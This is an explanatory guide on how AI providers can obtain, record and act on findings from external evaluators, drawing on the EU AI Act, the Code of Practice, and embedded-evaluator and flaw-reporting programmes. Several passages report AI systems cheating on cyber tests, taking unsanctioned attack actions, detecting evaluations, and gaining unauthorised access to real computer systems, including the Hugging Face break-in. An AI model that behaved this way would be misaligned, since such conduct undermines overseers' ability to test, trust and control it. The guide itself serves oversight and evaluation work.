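# Using external evaluation findings in post-deployment monitoring of AI systems

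## What external evaluations and post-market monitoring are

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model or product by people outside the organisation that makes it. Government institutes, charities and research groups run many of these tests, on both unreleased products and those already in public use. Post-market monitoring is the maker's own work, from a product's release until its withdrawal, to learn how the product behaves and whether anything needs correcting. The maker can use external evaluation results in this monitoring, provided it knows exactly what the evaluators tested.

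### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU's AI Act, whose definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work, such as a letting agency whose staff draft replies to tenants with ChatGPT. The Act leaves out personal, non-professional use, so a tenant at home who asks ChatGPT about a deposit is not a deployer.

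These roles can shift. Suppose a software firm buys access to one of OpenAI's models and builds its own assistant for letting agencies. The firm is now the provider of that assistant, the agencies are its deployers, and OpenAI is the provider of the underlying model. Each of them has only part of the evidence about the assistant.

The model is the trained network. The system is the product around it, including the standing instructions, web search and other tools, the filters, and the app. A safeguard is anything that helps prevent harmful output or action. Safeguards can be part of the model or the system, since a provider can train the model to refuse a request, put a filter in front of it, or ban the user's account.

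A version is one particular configuration of an AI system's weights, instructions, tools, settings and safeguards. Two people using ChatGPT on the same afternoon may be using different versions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several model families, versions and modes and reaches users through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Signatories of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025, Zacherl's online edition) likewise count variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model.

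An external evaluator is not always independent of the provider. Under the Code, an independent external evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. A security firm that earns most of its income from one AI company is external to it but would have trouble meeting this standard.

Definitions of monitoring differ in breadth. The AI Act's definition covers the collection and review of "experience gained from the use of AI systems", with a view to corrective or preventive action. Read narrowly, that would include complaints and logs but exclude laboratory tests by outsiders. The usual American term is post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies it to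 any measurement, including evaluation, of a system that is at least partly in operation. European practice also supports a broader meaning. The Code's signatories promise outside evaluators access to released models expressly to support monitoring, and the AI Act's Article 72 on high-risk systems, in the original wording on ai-act-law.eu, allows for data from deployers or "other sources".

### What outside testers find

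External findings come in four kinds, and a provider who confuses them will draw the wrong lesson.

Some external evaluations measure what a model can do. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI ran the models without the guardrails of the public versions, so the result reflects the model's own ability, and a ChatGPT subscriber could not necessarily get the same help.

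Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do without being asked. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model took unsanctioned attack actions in simulated cybersecurity exercises at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an earlier AISI study found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of its cyber tests in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, with no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. This suggests that such behaviour does not simply grow with ability, so a test of one may not stand in for a test of the other.

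Other findings concern how well safeguards hold. The security nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that, under identical tests, two of four leading models withstood every attack and the other two failed often.

Finally, testers can test the product as the public gets it. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. It found many reliable answers, but also outdated and inconsistent ones. For example, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

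Different kinds of finding are most useful in combination. A worrying capability result obtained with safeguards off is a reason to look for safeguard findings on the same model, because together they indicate how much of the capability an attacker could use. If a system names a former prime minister as the current one, the error may have little to do with the neural network, since the search tool may not have run that day.

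### The other inputs to monitoring

Outside tests add to several kinds of information that a provider already has, or should have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides these into data on how customers integrate and use a model, on the use of particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. In day-to-day work, this information consists of logs, user reports, incident reports and complaints from deployers.

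Logs are the best source on ordinary use in bulk. With them, a provider can count how often people ask for medical advice, read the system's answers, and notice a sudden rise in some type of request. But logs may hold personal data, and promises to business customers may bar a provider from sharing or examining them. Visibility is also limited. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, describe model developers who do not know how people use their model unless a customer tells them, and employers who cannot track staff use of chatbots through personal accounts. Logs also contain only what people have already tried, so they will not reveal a security hole that no attacker has found.

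User reports add the judgement of the user, who may know that an answer was wrong or did damage. But users can only report problems they notice, and someone who is confidently given last year's benefit rate as if it were current has no reason to complain. Those who do notice problems may give up on reporting them. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know the existing reporting channels, and that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed accepted anonymous reports. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

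Incident reports concern harm that has already happened, which makes them hard to dismiss. Longpre and colleagues separate an incident, a real event that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, from a flaw, a condition that makes a violation possible. Under the European Commission text, an incident is serious if it leads to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
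- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Incident reports suffer from selection bias. One participant in the CAISI workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, rarely make the news. Each public incident database also has its own criteria, so a rise in one and a fall in another may mean very little.

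Deployers see how the system performs in real work with their own documents, customers and staff. The letting agency will probably find out that its assistant misquotes notice periods long before OpenAI does. But each deployer sees only its own use of the system, and deployers at the workshops described trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases, which bring new features before anyone has worked out how to monitor them. A provider may therefore receive a complaint about a real fault without knowing which version produced it.

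All four depend on something happening in use and somebody recording it, whereas outside testers search for problems. They can try attacks that no ordinary customer would, and they can repeat the same question a month later. They usually cannot tell how many people run into a problem, so the provider has to check its own data for that.

### The order of the work

A provider can treat the handling of an external finding as eight steps. One of Full Fact's questions, about the money that asylum seekers receive to live on, makes a convenient example. Several chatbots quoted a weekly rate of £8.86, which £9.95 had replaced in June 2025, TRT Haber reports. A provider whose assistant made this mistake would go through roughly the following:

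1. Obtain the finding, meaning the exact questions, the full answers and their dates as well as the headline.
2. Tie it to a version. Which model answered, through which app, and was web search on?
3. Compare it with earlier rounds, where a round is one run of a repeated evaluation. A question that the assistant got right in July and wrong in August points to something that changed in between.
4. Judge what it implies for use. One stale rate may stand for a whole class of facts that change on a fixed date, such as fees, thresholds and entitlements.
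5. Check it against usage data, to see how often people ask such questions and whether the live answers contain the same error.
6. Act. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, has urged companies to make their models consult live, authoritative sources for time-sensitive facts, which would be one candidate.
7. Retest, with the original question and with others that the evaluator never asked. Correcting 22 answers by hand would improve the score and help almost nobody.
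8. Report the outcome to the evaluator, to deployers and, where the law requires it, to the regulator.

This order is a default, and urgency can change it. In 2025 a CAISI team tested the released ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and found previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes rapid feedback loops to resolve them. A provider should fix a flaw of that sort first, then search the logs for signs that someone had exploited it. Retesting tends to turn up new findings, and each of those goes through the steps from the beginning.

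### Why one test before release is not enough

A single test would be a small sample even if nothing changed, because the same input can produce different outputs. Several chatbots in Full Fact's trial, asked when England last won a major football trophy, gave the correct answer (2025) on some days and 2022 on others.

Providers continue to train models after release, connect them to new tools and let them use more computing power per answer. Signatories of the Code accept any of these changes, if material, as grounds for revising the justification they gave regulators for a model's risks. New tools deserve particular attention. A text-only assistant can give bad advice about a password, but once it controls a browser it can also type the password into the wrong site, which a release test of the text-only product would not have covered.

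Answers can also change without any action by the provider. From February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims it was checking, just before it published its articles and again afterwards. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing the new articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer.

The use of a system also changes as new groups of customers adopt it, people apply it to new tasks, and they integrate it with other products in ways nobody planned for. Rao and colleagues note that even after the most extensive pre-release testing, models do not always perform in real settings as the tests suggested. They also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

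Safeguards also change, sometimes for the better. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way around the rules of every system they tested. An old safeguard finding can therefore understate or overstate how well the current product is protected.

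Testing methods are the least obvious source of change, because they can affect the result even when the model stays the same. AISI said that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering it could improve on the December 2026 results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended, so they could score lower in a corrected rerun. Forecasts about tests also become outdated quickly. AISI had spent five months building the test network and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. After the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget.

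## Obtaining findings from outside evaluators

A provider can get findings from outsiders by commissioning a test, giving independent evaluators access to a model after release, working with a government institute, following research that outsiders publish on their own initiative, inviting reports of flaws, or watching public leaderboards. These routes differ in how much the tester can see and in how much say the provider has over the test and what the public hears about it.

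### The six routes

When a provider contracts an outside evaluator, the provider chooses the question to be tested. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says developers may do this to confirm their own results, add an independent method, or bring in expertise that their staff lack. The evaluator can often examine things the public cannot, such as unreleased models.

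In autumn 2026 two companies took this further with embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company for an extended period. Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, so even METR cannot tell how many customers a problem affects.

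Anthropic sorts its evaluators into tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier with the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic can require redactions in both upper tiers, but the evaluators can dispute them publicly.

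In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on the evaluation. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. For example, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview. Findings made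 under these restrictions can still be sound, but readers should look for a statement of what the evaluators asked for and did not get.

Government institutes also depend on the provider's cooperation, though not on its money. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) now links institutes and governments from ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the EU. Institutes tend to concentrate on the most capable models and the most serious risks, so a firm that sells an assistant to letting agencies should not rely on one to evaluate its product.

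Anyone with an account can test a public product, as Full Fact did, and the provider may first learn of the result from a newspaper. Security researchers also test these products. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. Researchers who run such tests may fear a ban or a lawsuit. Many speakers at the workshop therefore called for safe harbours, meaning legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

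Leaderboards such as FAR.AI's compare several companies' models on the same tests, so a provider can see whether a weakness is specific to its own product. But engineers can learn almost nothing from a rank about what to fix, so the provider should ask for the transcripts behind it.

The ratings below are rough, and the terms of a particular contract or programme can change any of them.

| Route | Independence | Depth | Frequency | Main cost to the provider |
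|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted or embedded test | Weakest by default, as the provider picks the tester | Greatest | Per release or contract | Fees, staff time, computing |
| Evaluator access after release | Good, if selection follows published criteria | Moderate to great | Whenever evaluators choose | Free access, security |
| Government institute | Good, but access is often voluntary | Great | Mostly major releases | Staff time, computing |
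| Unsolicited research | Strongest | Public product only | Irregular | Little until something needs fixing |
| Bug bounties and flaw reports | Good, though the provider sets the scope | Usually the public product only | Continuous | Staff to sort reports, rewards |
| Public leaderboards | Varies with who runs them | Shallow | Often with each new model | Little |

### Access after release under the Code

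The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) sets the most detailed terms for testing a released model. These terms bind signatories that make the most capable general models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They cover large risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control and mass manipulation. They don't cover errors such as a chatbot quoting last year's benefit rate, so the chatbot's provider needs one of the other routes to hear about those.

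Under Measure 3.5, a signatory gives "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers, where these exist;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as one without training to refuse requests, along with its chains of thought where available.

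Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The public version refuses, but the version with the fewest safeguards answers competently. The evaluator now knows that the refusal is what keeps users from getting this help, so any later report of a way around it is urgent. The same report would matter much less if the less protected version had also failed to give a competent answer. The chain of thought may also show that the model suspected a test.

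The signatory can grant access through a programming interface, on its premises, on hardware that it supplies, or by publishing the model's weights. It need not grant access to a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, a model must not raise risk scenarios materially different from those of a reference model that the signatory can already treat as safe, score more than negligibly higher than that model on relevant light benchmarks, or have any known feature likely to add materially to the risk.

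The signatory then publishes its criteria for choosing among applicants. The criteria, security rules and number of evaluators may differ by type of access, so a company could admit twenty groups to the public version and two to the less protected one.

The signatory may access, store and analyse the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It may not train its models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A model trained on the test questions would do better in the next round even if it were no safer.

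The signatory also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. A lawsuit or an account ban would break this promise. In return, evaluators must:

- not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission;
- not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and delete as soon as legally feasible any that they come across;
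- not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day the signatory learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for instance if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The provider should start searching its logs as soon as it learns of the findings, without waiting for publication.

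Measure 3.5 does not specify how many evaluators are adequate or require any evaluator to apply. A signatory could therefore publish reasonable criteria, attract only two overworked applicants and receive no findings for a year.

### External tests in the full risk assessment

Appendix 3.5 of the Code is stricter because it requires signatories to ensure that an independent external evaluation takes place. This evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before release. The signatory repeats that assessment when the case for accepting a model's risks weakens materially, but can keep any parts that are still appropriate.

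Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are assessing, skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they see. In return, they get enough access, information, time and money to do the job well. Access may extend to activations and gradients, the numbers a network produces as it computes and learns. Information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and past results. The budget should cover repeat runs and engineers who can find the bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. For most risks and methods, the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing a test.

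Outside investigators sometimes get much less. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say have significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

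A signatory can go without an external test if its model is similarly safe or safer, by the standard described above, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had argued for third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The drafters adopted a search of about that length but kept the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which probably spares far more models from testing.

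The rules on data also differ from those in Measure 3.5. During these tests, a signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A provider should negotiate that permission before the test begins, because without the transcripts it will struggle to reproduce a finding or compare it with a later one.

### Qualification and independence

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) list several threats to an evaluator's independence: heavy reliance on one client, staff who still own shares from an earlier job at an AI company, and assessors who later go to work for a company they assessed. They cite research on financial auditing, which found that such incentives bias findings towards what management wants.

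Auditors in other fields already work under independence rules. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that, under the EU's Digital Services Act, whether an auditor counts as independent of a large online platform depends partly on what services it sold the platform in the previous 12 months. AI companies have begun to set their own conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

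The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, wants to score evaluators instead of leaving each provider to judge them. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes criteria for qualification, which covers expertise in the relevant field and skill in evaluating systemic risk, and for independence, which has much the same meaning as in the Code.

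Participants received the proposal positively but had some concerns. They suggested ways to clarify the scoring system and to score financial and management independence. Financial independence is probably difficult to score because an evaluator can depend on a company in so many ways. An evaluator that accepts no fee may still be unable to work without a company's free computing credits. The AI Office says its report reflects its current view, which may change.

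According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which announced the July workshop, the scores would not apply to the Act's scientific panel or to experts whom the Commission may appoint itself. Embedded evaluators may face further criteria. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, the Commission asks whether these evaluators need their own qualification tiers, who should award them, and whether individuals should rotate or observe a cooling-off period.

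Until there is an agreed way to score evaluators' independence, a provider can ask each evaluator what share of its income comes from AI companies, which companies its staff own stock in, and where they recently worked. The provider can then publish the answers with the findings.

### Flaw reports

Most flaw reports arrive through a form or an inbox. In a bug bounty, the provider also pays for valid reports. Anthropic takes reports through the platform HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd. Groups such as MITRE, a US research organisation, accept reports about any company's system.

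Longpre and colleagues, who build on a 2025 paper about flaw disclosure, found that forms for reporting AI flaws differ widely in what they request. MITRE's form has 53 fields, while OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven. The types of flaws that programmes accept also vary. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, which manipulate a model through its input, but its reward programme accepts only three. A researcher whose attack works on several companies' chatbots may have to fill in a separate form for each.

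FLARE-AI, a reporting system released in 2026, lets people send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, in a format their software can read. The reporter first classifies the problem, and the answers determine which later questions appear. The form has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and the reporter can download the completed report. A useful report identifies the system, describes the flaw and who it affects, gives the steps to reproduce it, and attaches evidence.

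Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted a short form and the people who would receive the reports wanted detail, so the team made many of the questions conditional. These trials improved the form, but they cannot show that providers fix flaws faster as a result.

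### Objections to wider access

Security is the most serious objection to giving outside evaluators access, especially to versions with few safeguards. Each extra person with access adds a risk of leaks, and the tests can go wrong. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing after three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Anthropic resumed the testing in August 2026 with new controls.

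A provider can reduce these risks without refusing access by admitting fewer people, keeping them on its own premises or hardware, and checking how they handle secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which also limit what METR's own staff know. Refusing access also makes evaluations less informative. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes evaluators who can only send questions and read answers as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe. The Claude incidents are a strong argument for better containment, which a provider also needs for its in-house tests.

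Small providers have the most difficulty with the cost of outside evaluation. Smaller signatories of the Code can ask the AI Office for support, and the exemption for similar models removes some tests. Koivula and Tlaie see the TÜV, Germany's inspection bodies, as a model for trusted third parties. The first TÜV grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. AI companies have not settled who pays for outside evaluation. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

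An evaluator who relies on a company's goodwill for another invitation has a reason to soften bad news. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies. Company staff may also be wary of talking to evaluators. Two people whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information.

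METR's record is the best evidence against the objection. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low. METR's reviewers wrote in the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published the update alongside its original review and explained the differences. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access. However, METR is unusually well known, and a small firm with one big client might not feel as free to criticize.

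Contracts can help secure findings from outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for funding that continues after an unflattering result, payment that does not depend on the findings, and direct contact with the company's board. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers, provided the contract sets a final date for publishing.

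### Planning the rounds

The provider still has to settle how many evaluators to use, how often, on which versions, and what should trigger an extra round.

For the worst risks, using two evaluators with different methods is worth the expense. If they agree, the provider can trust the result more, and if they disagree, it learns that the result depends heavily on the method. One evaluator is usually enough for a narrow question, such as whether a patch works.

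How often a provider should seek outside reviews depends on how fast the model changes and how long a review takes. Signatories update the Model Report, the document that justifies a model's risks to the AI Office, at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Outside reviews can take a good part of that time. METR lists its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as published on 20 October and 5 November. The May review of the February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A provider that wants findings in time for a half-yearly update should probably engage its evaluators about three months ahead and use cheaper automated tests in between.

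The choice of versions to test should reflect actual use as well as danger. Measure 3.5 points to the most capable version, but most customers may be using a smaller, cheaper one. Tests for everyday errors should use that version. The provider of the letting agencies' assistant should also have someone test the assistant itself, with its instructions and documents in place, because OpenAI's results cover only the underlying model.

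As for triggers, signatories run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing power, user numbers or new tools. A material change to the model calls for a new full assessment. One is also due when:

- people begin to use the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one, including a competitor's;
- better testing methods, or doubts about the old tests, undermine the earlier results.

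If the provider changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the assessment before releasing the change, but incidents happen without warning. The provider should therefore agree on access, confidentiality and publication terms with at least one evaluator in advance, so that testing can begin within days of an incident.

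## Recording a finding and matching it to the version in use

Evaluators report findings in many forms, from long technical reports to screenshots on social media. Before comparing a finding with earlier ones or acting on it, the provider should record exactly what the evaluator tested, then check whether customers use the same version.

### The finding record

A good record lets an engineer who has never spoken to the evaluator rerun the test. Some fields are easy to fill in badly.

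The version identifier should be the most specific one available, such as a dated snapshot or a build number. The access route matters even when the model is the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to reject requests sent through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, if they asked for fewer than 16 tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI's own programming interface still accepted such requests.

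A score is hard to interpret without the scoring method. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, lists the number of questions, the number of repeats, the scoring method and the tools for its tests. One of them, GDPval-AA, has 220 tasks, which each model attempts once. A panel of judges then compares pairs of outputs to produce scores on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. A score of 1700 would mean that the judges tended to prefer a model's work to the DeepSeek model's, but it would not show how many tasks the model got right.

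The evaluator's interests belong in the record even when nobody suspects bias. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether nine companies were serving Meta's Llama models faithfully. Percy Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services passed every test, as did Azure's and Deepinfra's. The researchers disclosed this connection. It is no reason to throw out the result, but a reader should know about it.

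Finally, the provider should ask when the evaluator intends to publish. People who receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that the planned publication date was critical for setting priorities, yet only two of the 12 reporting systems in their survey collected it.

The record below is invented. The provider is the software firm that sells an assistant to letting agencies, and it received the finding on 24 November.

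| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Assistant quotes an out-of-date notice period |
| Version tested | Assistant build 4.7, on the model snapshot of 12 August 2026 |
| Test dates | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Access route | Agency web portal, staff login, from the UK |
| System instructions | Firm's standard text, revision 31, plus one agency's additions |
| Tools | Search of agency documents on, web search off |
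| Reasoning effort | Medium (the default) |
| Safeguards | All standard filters on |
| Trials | 8 questions, 5 attempts each; 14 of 40 answers wrong, all on three questions |
| Scoring | Two housing advisers marked answers against current official guidance |
| Transcripts | All 40, with times |
| Evaluator's interests | Charity that campaigns for tenants; no money from the firm |
| Publication | 7 December |
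| Live version on receipt | Build 4.9, since 20 November; same model, new document search |
| Owner | Head of document search |

The evaluator cannot supply the last two entries. The finding is uncertain for the live version, because the new document search may have removed the error or spread it to more questions. The firm has to rerun the test on build 4.9 to find out.

Transcripts are worth keeping in full, even though they take up space. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory's Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Signatories also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least 10 years after a model's release.

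### When nobody uses what the evaluator tested

The simplest mismatch is age. An evaluator may spend two months on a snapshot that the provider replaces in the third week.

Unplanned changes are harder to spot. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. In the same year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system instructions three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. Release notes list only the changes that somebody intended to announce, so a provider should match a finding to its own deployment logs for the hours of the test.

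The access route can also cause a mismatch. A developer who calls a model through the API may not get the consumer app's filters, instructions or search tool. An attack that works through the API may therefore fail in the app, and the app may repeat outdated information from a web page that the model can't retrieve without the search tool.

Some evaluators deliberately test a version without safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for the cyber tests it reported in December 2026. Ordinary customers cannot get that version. The record should prominently say "safeguards off" so that nobody mistakes the result for a description of the public product or closes the finding as irrelevant.

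### How settings alter a score

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much work a model does before answering, can affect results as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports the same model's results on an interactive reasoning test with two harnesses (the software that runs a model through a test). The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

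| Effort | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 98.0% with another. A provider also cannot safely guess the score at an untested setting. For example, with the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

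The test also needs a version number. In a September article, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 at maximum effort, four points below the 57 in the table. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, the firm's Korean-language page on the model, attributes the 57 to version 5.0 of the index, which combines nine tests. The firm most likely revised the index between the two scores. Someone who compared only the numbers would conclude that the model had improved.

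### Evidence that hosted models change

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% with the March 2023 version to 51.1% with the June version. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. It called almost every number composite, which was correct for about half of them. With a prompt that asked only for a yes or no, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

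"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared two separately dated snapshots of GPT-4, both available through OpenAI's API. People often cite the study as proof that OpenAI secretly changed a model, but it is better evidence that a finding about one snapshot can fail to hold for the next, even when both are called GPT-4.

In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that nobody had labelled. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from 10 companies for more than four months and recorded log probabilities, which measure how likely the model considers each possible next token. These vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 in models with public weights and none in the 19 OpenAI services.

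xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply when asked about some of the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned.

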